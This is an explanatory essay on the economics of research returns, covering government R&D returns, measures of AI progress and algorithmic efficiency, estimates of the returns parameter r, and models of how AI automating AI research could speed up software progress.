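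Suppose everyone stopped doing research for one year and the economy missed 1% of technological growth, leaving output 1% lower in every later year. If people value next year's dollar at 5% less than this year's, that permanent loss is worth 20% of a year's GDP today. Stopping research would save about 2.7% of GDP, the average research intensity of OECD countries. In this simplified calculation, each dollar of research would bring in a little over 7 dollars.

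Jones and Summers then lower their estimate of the return to account for the cost of the equipment that new ideas require and the delay before ideas spread, and raise it to account for benefits that GDP misses, such as better health. They conclude that the benefits are many times the cost even under conservative assumptions. ITIF (2020) summarised an earlier draft's range as 4 to 20 dollars per dollar spent.

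The biggest assumption is that research causes the growth. If half of that 1% came from people learning on the job or tinkering outside any research budget, the return in the simplified calculation would be half as large. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy finds the thought experiment compelling but wants to check it against data, and notes that it combines public and private research. The thought experiment therefore cannot show whether government spending earns a higher or lower return than the average.

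Research budgets often change because the economy has changed, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. To address this, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined the history of every significant postwar change in research funding at five large US federal agencies. They identified the changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the economy and tracked what happened afterwards. More money for non-defence research led to more innovation and, in the long run, to higher business productivity.

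In their latest version, from December 2025, they estimate a return of 140% to 210% on non-defence research. If that is an annual rate, an extra dollar in the accumulated stock of such research adds $1.40 to $2.10 to output in a year. An earlier version estimated 150% to 300%, according to ITIF (2024). The 2023 version attributed about a quarter of business productivity growth to government research, according to ITIF (2023). Defence research showed no significant effect on productivity, perhaps because the military keeps much of it secret for years.

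Returns this high give reason for doubt, since few investments pay back their cost within a year. The method has to estimate slow effects, spread over many years, from a limited number of budget changes, so the finding that returns are positive is more believable than the exact percentage.

The space race is a useful counterexample because people often propose crash programmes like it as a model. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress created NASA, and by 1961 President Kennedy had committed the country to a Moon landing. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) uses the Soviet rivalry to isolate research money that reached American industries for geopolitical reasons rather than because of local economic promise. It finds that research by NASA's contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related manufacturing, but that the overall economic effect was modest.

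In a Florida State University statement (2026), Shawn Kantor said, "Our research shows a more nuanced story." The statement describes the gains as concentrated in certain industries and regions. NASA is a civilian agency, so its programme belongs to the non-defence research for which Fieldhouse and Mertens find such high returns. Both findings can be true, because an average across agencies can hide a weak programme. Kantor and Whalley also looked at manufacturing, which would leave out much of the later value of technologies such as weather satellites. NASA spent the money mainly to reach the Moon, which it did, rather than to raise the productivity of American factories.

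### High returns and falling productivity

Research productivity is the percentage gain in technology per researcher, while the return on research is the dollar value of that gain per dollar spent. A 1% gain is worth more in a bigger economy.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 1 trillion dollars a year, 10,000 researchers, each costing 100,000 dollars, raise output by 1%. They cost 1 billion dollars and add 10 billion a year. Some decades later, the economy produces 4 trillion dollars, researchers cost 200,000 dollars each, and raising output by 1% takes 40,000 of them. They cost 8 billion dollars and add 40 billion a year. Research productivity, measured as the percentage increase in output per researcher, has fallen by three quarters, but the yearly gain per dollar spent has only halved, from 10 dollars to 5. The research is still an excellent investment.

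The idea production function allows a more direct test, because in that model the benefit of a year's research fades. If everyone skipped a year, the ideas they missed would still be there, and would be easier to find than the ones researchers would otherwise have moved on to. With β at 3 and technology growing by 1% a year, the economy makes up about 3% of the remaining gap each year. Including this in the earlier calculation lowers the value of the lost output from 20% of a year's GDP to 12.5%, but a dollar of research still brings in about $4.60.

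A business that pays for research does not collect all of the benefit, because competitors copy its work and customers share the gain. Romer's model likewise implies that markets left to themselves devote too few people to research. A government can therefore have good reason to spend more on research even if the extra money will not permanently raise growth.

The return on research falls if research takes a growing share of output without speeding up growth. If the rate of technological growth had stayed the same since 2000, the rise in the share of world output spent on research would by itself have cut the average return by about a quarter.

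## What extra research input has yielded in AI

AI has improved far faster than crops or medicines, and research on it probably has higher returns. Most estimates of the returns parameter, r, for AI software are around 1 or higher, compared with about a third for the American economy. But the AI estimates are much less reliable, because AI developers increased their compute, staff and data at the same time. Much of the progress that researchers used to credit to better algorithms now seems to have come from better data and running a few good algorithms on much bigger computers.

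### Three ways to measure AI progress

One measure of progress is the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If training once took 1,000 chips for a month and now takes 100 of the same chips for the same time, it has become ten times as efficient. This measure can keep improving even if the best models get no better.

Another measure is a combined score on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. A single benchmark rarely stays useful for long, because models reach top scores within a few years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to link old benchmarks to new ones by placing every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

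Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index rose by about 6 points a year among conventional models between March 2023 and early 2025. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the faster trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, implied a score of about 166 for mid-September, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month. Points have no meaning outside the index, so nobody can convert 14 points a year into a gain in usefulness.

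The third measure is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and estimates how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is 50%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's job for a day, because METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to score, and the people it timed had no more background knowledge than a new hire would.

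METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that AI models' time horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. METR later fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, as its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports. The correction barely changed the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158.

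However, METR is running out of hard tasks. It considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In October 2026, METR's data still lacked horizons for the newest models.

The recent speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier because a computer can check the answers. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it. Developers also started using more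 inference compute and reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the speed-up could come from new ideas, more compute or both.

### Effective compute

Forecasters combine hardware and software into one measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If a developer uses 10 times as much compute as it did two years ago, with methods that need only a fifth as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown 50-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the growth between them, which in this example attributes 59% to compute and 41% to better methods.

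The gain in efficiency is usually called algorithmic progress, though most estimates also include better training data. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers work out how much of the improvement extra compute explains and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists calculate total factor productivity in the same way, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out.

An early estimate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Hernandez and Brown also cite a 2013 review by Grace, who found that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Grace considered those figures optimistic, partly because fast-moving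 fields are more likely to be noticed.

For years, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provided the standard estimate for language models. It used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted text, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, or 22,000 times over the whole period. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in the same years, so by the logarithmic method it accounts for roughly 60% of the progress.

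Newer estimates based on published models tend to be higher. The statistical method behind Epoch AI's index implies that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability (*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the evidence and guesses a tenfold reduction a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

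One estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is higher still. It tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute. Many such models come from followers, who can copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. The follower's total excludes the compute that went into the leader's model, so copying can look like a huge gain in efficiency.

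Small samples also make efficiency gains hard to estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold a month, it would rise by an implausible 244-million-fold (5¹²) in a year.

Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time at six to eight months, but they measured different things. Ho and colleagues studied the compute needed for training, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a guess. The third source, *The Price of Progress* (2025), started from the price of running finished models, which falls 5- to 10-fold a year at a given performance. It then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, which left about threefold a year for algorithms.

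### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period and measuring how much compute each innovation saved.

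Most of the innovations improved efficiency only slightly. Together, the tested innovations, including the move to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding generous estimates for innovations that could not be tested brings the total to about 76 times, a tiny fraction of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then varied the size of the models. The Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. A little algebra explains why. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a) under the old design and C^(−b) under the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. To match an old model, the new design then needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so:

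efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If a were 0.07 and b were 0.10, the gain would grow about eightfold with every thousandfold increase in compute. If a and b were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale, which is the assumption behind the older estimates.

Extending these curves to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better split of compute between larger models and more training text. The other innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6.

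These numbers come from the team's autumn 2026 revision. The first version gave a gain of more than 20,000-fold at somewhat larger budgets, which seemed to explain nearly everything that Ho and colleagues had found. The revised total implies a gain of about 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the older estimate, and leaves a 6.5-fold gap that better data or many small improvements might explain.

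The extrapolation is very long. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the 2023 budgets were more than 100,000 times as large as those of the LSTM experiments. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the two big changes still accounted for most of the explained gain, but the total is sensitive to that gap.

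If they are right, growth in computing power accounts for part of the apparently steady flow of new ideas. Training budgets grow about fourfold a year, which by itself would raise the efficiency of a modern type of Transformer by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A developer with a small budget would also have seen much less algorithmic progress than OpenAI or Google.

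### How much comes from better data

Algorithms have not changed enough to explain the highest estimates of efficiency gains. Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text they filter heavily or generate with other models.

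Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and model design in a controlled experiment. They took a published model design and a public data set from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newest data made training 12.0 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest design made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year. The two gains overlap, since multiplying them would give a factor of 44.

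The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering matters most in small models, which have little capacity to waste. They also argue that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't show. They did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since 2024. Data and scale probably both matter. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

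Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also gives a low estimate of algorithmic progress with data and model size held fixed, at around 1.6 times a year. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, better methods account for 25% of the growth in effective compute at Gundlach's rate, and 62% at Ho's rate of 10 times a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that compute and software each drove half of recent progress. That falls within this range, but the evidence doesn't favour it over, say, 35% for software.

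### Estimates of r for software

The crudest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates that American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. The paper's more elaborate method gives about 0.25.

These data also provide only weak evidence that research input affects productivity at all. The effect was not statistically significant, so anyone who relies on the estimate needs other reasons to believe that research drives growth. The same problem can arise in software, where the records are shorter.

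Computer chess has unusually good records. The open-source program Stockfish has ratings for its successive versions from 2013 to 2024. Erdil and colleagues used the known effect of faster computers on playing strength to convert these ratings into efficiency, with a gain of 99 rating points equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. Progress was uneven, with a sudden jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

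The input is harder to measure. A count of people working on the best chess engines would grow quickly while the field was young, which would lower r, while a count of everyone working on game-playing programs would grow more slowly and raise it. Either count would leave out the growing amount of compute that developers used to test their changes. For other software fields, Erdil and colleagues had so few observations that they needed to combine them with prior assumptions about the likely values. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed, with values above 1 possible.

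*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were very wide. Papers are also a poor measure of input. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work behind a technique that language models rely on.

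Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025:

r = growth of efficiency ÷ (compute's share × growth of compute + labour's share × growth of staff)

The estimate used continuous growth rates of 1.3 for compute (3.7-fold a year) and 0.85 for research staff (2.3-fold a year). With compute weighted at about two thirds, total research input grew at a rate of 1.15. Efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year, so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth, was just under 1. Other estimates of efficiency growth give very different values of r.

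| Source of the efficiency estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 3-fold | 0.95 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.6 |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10-fold | 2.0 |

The first two rows rely on experiments with small models and cover different years from the OpenAI data, so they are not serious estimates of OpenAI's returns. But the table shows that uncertainty about efficiency alone can move r from well below 1 to well above it.

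Two other errors affect the estimate of r in opposite directions. It leaves out academic research, which also benefits OpenAI. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own, so including them would lower the growth of input and raise r. But if much of the gain in efficiency came from using the same algorithms in bigger training runs, the formula wrongly attributes that gain to research, and the true r is lower. The evidence that r is above a third is fairly strong, since only the lowest efficiency estimates bring it close to that level, but the evidence that it is above 1 is weak.

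### Can researchers replace compute?

The formula for r treats research input as one quantity, but AI research needs both people's work and compute for experiments. More researchers could design better experiments and so need fewer of them, or they could end up waiting for chips. Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

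F is total research input, K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

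The table below shows how much research input rises when labour increases but compute does not, if both have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.83, to show that unlimited labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With 10 times the labour, elasticities of 0.83 and 1 give almost the same result. Data from a period when the balance between labour and compute changed only moderately would therefore hardly distinguish the two, even though they imply very different limits.

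Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They measured how much the ratio of compute to staff changed with the ratio of their prices. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

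That calculation assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research however large the leading models become. Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

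The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price per operation halves while the leading models need ten times as many operations. A full-scale experiment then costs five times as much. If staff pay has only doubled and a company still spends a larger share of its budget on experiments, it evidently can't easily replace experiments with people.

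Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and pieced together much of the pay data from job advertisements and similar sources. Their headcounts included staff who did no research. They had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

This last assumption especially weakens the second specification. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-scale experiments never changes. The regression can then show only whether staff numbers responded to pay and chip prices, not what companies do when they can run more experiments. The ratio is also a doubtful measure of experiments, since Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year.

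Still, the reasoning behind the second specification has some support. Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable changes look modest in small models. Researchers can avoid some large experiments by extrapolating from small ones, but both observations suggest they can't avoid all of them. Some complementarity therefore seems more likely than a σ of 2.58. The limit on progress depends heavily on the degree of complementarity, which is unknown.

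### Why the causes are hard to separate

All of these estimates have the same problem: the possible causes of AI progress grew together, so very different explanations fit the record equally well. Epoch AI reports that compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Over the same period, both companies hired quickly and improved their data and algorithms.

Two different processes could produce the same historical record of efficiency gains. In the first, researchers discover improvements that raise efficiency by 63% every year, whatever the size of the model. In the second, they discover nothing after the first year, but their one good algorithm becomes more efficient in proportion to the 0.35th power of compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, efficiency in the second case also rises by about 63% a year. The records would differ only if compute stopped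 growing, in which case progress would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

More years of similar data help surprisingly little. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that if two causes have a correlation of c, the data are worth only 1 − c² as much for separating their effects as they would be if the causes were uncorrelated. In the American productivity data, the correlation between research input and the level of technology is 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are worth only about three. The ratio r = λ/β can still be estimated fairly well if research does drive productivity, but duplication (λ) and the rising difficulty of new ideas (β) can't be told apart.

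Differences between companies cause a related bias. The companies with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, so researchers comparing their models with other companies' can attribute the effect of algorithms to compute, or the reverse. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress either faster or substantially slower.

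### Experiments that would help

The most direct test, proposed by Ho and Whitfill, would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare the teams' discoveries. If a team with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, researchers would be good substitutes for compute. Varying the number of researchers as well would show whether the value of extra researchers depends on how much compute they have. The discoveries would then need testing in larger models, since a small compute budget might favour tricks that work only in small models.

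Repeating the experiments of Gundlach's team and of Patel and Han with much larger models would help to separate the effects of data, algorithms and scale. Cost is the main obstacle. Few organisations besides the leading developers can afford the training runs needed to test whether an innovation works at the size of the leading models.

Unplanned changes in staff or compute could provide some of the same evidence more cheaply. If a new data centre opens six months late for reasons unrelated to research, the developer has the staff it planned for but less compute, and its progress over those months would show how much the missing chips mattered. The sudden departure of a research team would show the effect of losing staff while compute stayed the same. American restrictions on chip exports to China have also limited some developers' compute for political reasons, but those developers can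 learn from American models, so their progress would partly reflect other companies' research. Researchers would need monthly records of experiments, staff and compute to study any of these events, and developers have such records but rarely publish them.

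## What happens when AI does AI research

AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. If they did all of the research, each improvement in AI would increase the research effort going into the next one, even on the same chips. Progress would then keep speeding up if the returns parameter, r, were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. AI now saves researchers a lot of time, but this feedback is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

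### Research input that grows with software

In the idea production function, the growth of technology depends on research input, S, and on how advanced technology already is, A. So far, S has grown because companies hired people and bought chips. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. A is now the quality of that software. If an improvement halves the compute that one AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

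growth rate of A = θ × A^λ × A^(−β) = θ × A^(λ−β)

Each software improvement adds researchers, which raises growth through λ, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers growth through β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They also show that the link between A and S is uncertain. If software improves so that finished models need less computing power to run, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers. But better training methods produce a more capable model rather than more copies of it, and Chan and colleagues have to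 assume that this is worth a proportional increase in researchers. Existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, for which the link is weaker.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states the condition more generally. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. One low elasticity can therefore stop progress from accelerating. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, but a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI only 0.7% more useful for research. The exponent then falls from 0.1 to −0.08 (0.6 × 0.7 − 0.5), and progress slows down.

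### Two cases worked through

With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 50% faster. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality takes about 7% less time than the one before (2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93). If β is 0.75, each doubling takes about 11% more time (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11). In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
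|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 100% | 111% |
| Time to a thousandfold improvement | 3.7 years | 5 years | 8.3 years |
| Time to a millionfold improvement | 5.6 years | 10 years | 32 years |
| Time to a billionfold improvement | 6.5 years | 15 years | 99 years |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. The first three doublings take 17 months when β is 0.5 and 20 months when it is 0.75, and the error in any measure of AI progress could easily hide that difference.

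The accelerating case can't go on forever, because every task takes some minimum amount of computation. Software can't improve past that point, so r must eventually fall below 1. Without a limit, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have to solve some problems one after another and that chips can only run so fast. Nobody knows how far away these limits are. If improvement stopped at a thousandfold, the accelerating case would reach that point only 15 months sooner than steady progress.

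Whether progress speeds up depends on r, and how quickly depends on the gap between λ and β. Chan and colleagues use averages from three fields of AI research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which give an r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

The λ in that calculation looks too high. A value of 1.40 means ten times as many researchers would make 25 times as much progress, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the things that could slow AI research. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years. Software would also have to become about a million times better first, compared with a few hundred times in their calculation, so it would be much more likely to reach its limits before then.

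### The main models, and what spending does in them

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, assumes that AI's abilities rise continuously with effective compute. In its model, as AI becomes more useful, developers spend more on chips, research and training runs, and AI takes over more tasks, including some of the research on chips and software. Davidson uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing part of the economy's work to doing all of it.

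The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the harder jobs need. Suppose AI that can do every job needs 10,000 times as much as AI that can do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help with research raises that growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the takeoff lasts three years.

Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten. AI well beyond human ability would follow within another year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone rerun the simulations with different assumptions.

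*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, calculates the level of spending rather than assuming it. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output between consumption, AI chips, hardware and software research, and other capital, choosing the mix that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. Investment in AI adds to effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Expanding too quickly is costly because chip factories and data centres take time to build.

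GATE produces scenarios rather than a single forecast, and the planner's choices are a poor guide to what companies will spend, because the planner counts benefits that no company could collect and, in the basic version, knows the future. Users can switch on two features that should lower investment. One makes the planner ignore some of the wider benefits of research, and the other makes it unsure how much compute automation will take. The model leaves out both data shortages and productivity growth from research outside AI.

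Forethought, a non-profit research group, has studied a feedback loop that needs no extra spending on hardware. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI systems do all AI research, software progress might keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their estimate depends on r, on how much software progress jumps when AI takes over the research, and on how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. These figures are based largely on their own guesses about the inputs.

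In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), progress in one field of research makes researchers in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. As in the accelerating case above, the equations no longer describe anything real at that point, so the result is best read as a prediction of very fast growth within that time.

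A simplified example with two fields shows how 5% could matter so much. Suppose r is 0.8 for AI software, so software progress on its own would slow down. Chips have an r of about 5. If AI does 5% of chip research, a 1% larger AI workforce adds 0.05% to chip research input, which eventually improves chips by 0.25% (5 × 0.05). Better chips and better software both enlarge the AI workforce, so the two effects add up to 1.05 (0.8 + 0.25). Because the total is above 1, progress speeds up. The example ignores the years it takes to design and manufacture new chips, which would considerably delay the hardware part of the loop.

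| Model | What improves AI | Role of spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Effective compute | Grows as AI becomes more useful | About three years from 20% to 100% of jobs |
| *GATE* | Effective compute | A planner chooses it, and extra output raises it | Scenarios that depend on the user's assumptions |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Software alone | None once AI does all the research | About 60% chance of three years' progress in under one |
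| Davidson and colleagues | Research in several linked fields | Higher output pays for more research | Explosive growth within six years in one simulation |

Research spending therefore matters most before AI can do all AI research. It pays for the systems that might take over the work and the chips they would run on. After that, software progress might no longer depend on a growing budget, although more money would still speed it up in three of the four models.

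### What could hold the feedback back

The need for compute to run experiments is probably the most serious obstacle, because more AI researchers don't create more chips. Suppose research input is K^γ × L^(1−γ), where K is research compute and L is labour, and only labour grows with software. Progress then speeds up only if r is above 1/(1 − γ). If γ, the weight on compute, is two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, r has to be above 3 rather than 1. Even the most generous efficiency estimate implied an r of about 2 for OpenAI.

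The usual reply is that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If they can run twice as many useful experiments whenever software becomes twice as good, both inputs grow and the threshold for r goes back to 1. The reply fails if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, because a fixed stock of chips can only run so many of those, however good the software is. The evidence is mixed on whether researchers need experiments that large.

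The historical estimates of r may also be too high for a fixed stock of chips, because growing compute probably produced some of the gains they are based on. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, such as giving a model better tools.

Another objection is that some tasks are hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 10% at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues find that, in their model, such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. But there are hardly any data on which tasks will remain or how much they will slow research down.

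Training time is another limit, because some runs take three months or more. A developer that needs a full training run for each new generation of AI can complete only about four generations a year, however many researchers it has. Each generation could still be a bigger step than the last. Developers can also keep improving an existing model with further, cheaper training, or find methods that reach the same level with a shorter run. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mathematically analyzes the effect of the time between rounds of research, but there is no direct evidence on how much this delay would matter in practice.

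Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in mathematics and programming, and it may suit AI research too, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and check whether the result improved. Reinforcement learning works less well for judging whether a research question is worth asking.

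The large number of AI systems that could do research raises another problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job that takes a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could match the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. This assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than current AI and that OpenAI reserves no chips for customers.

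If a company suddenly went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million artificial ones, its progress would be 250 times as fast with a λ of 0.6. No data cover an increase anywhere near that large. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that standard growth models are wrong to assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Adding researchers, human or artificial, helps only if there are useful tasks they can do at the same time, and at some point those tasks may run out. Automating research would probably still lead to a technological explosion, according to the article, but perhaps later.

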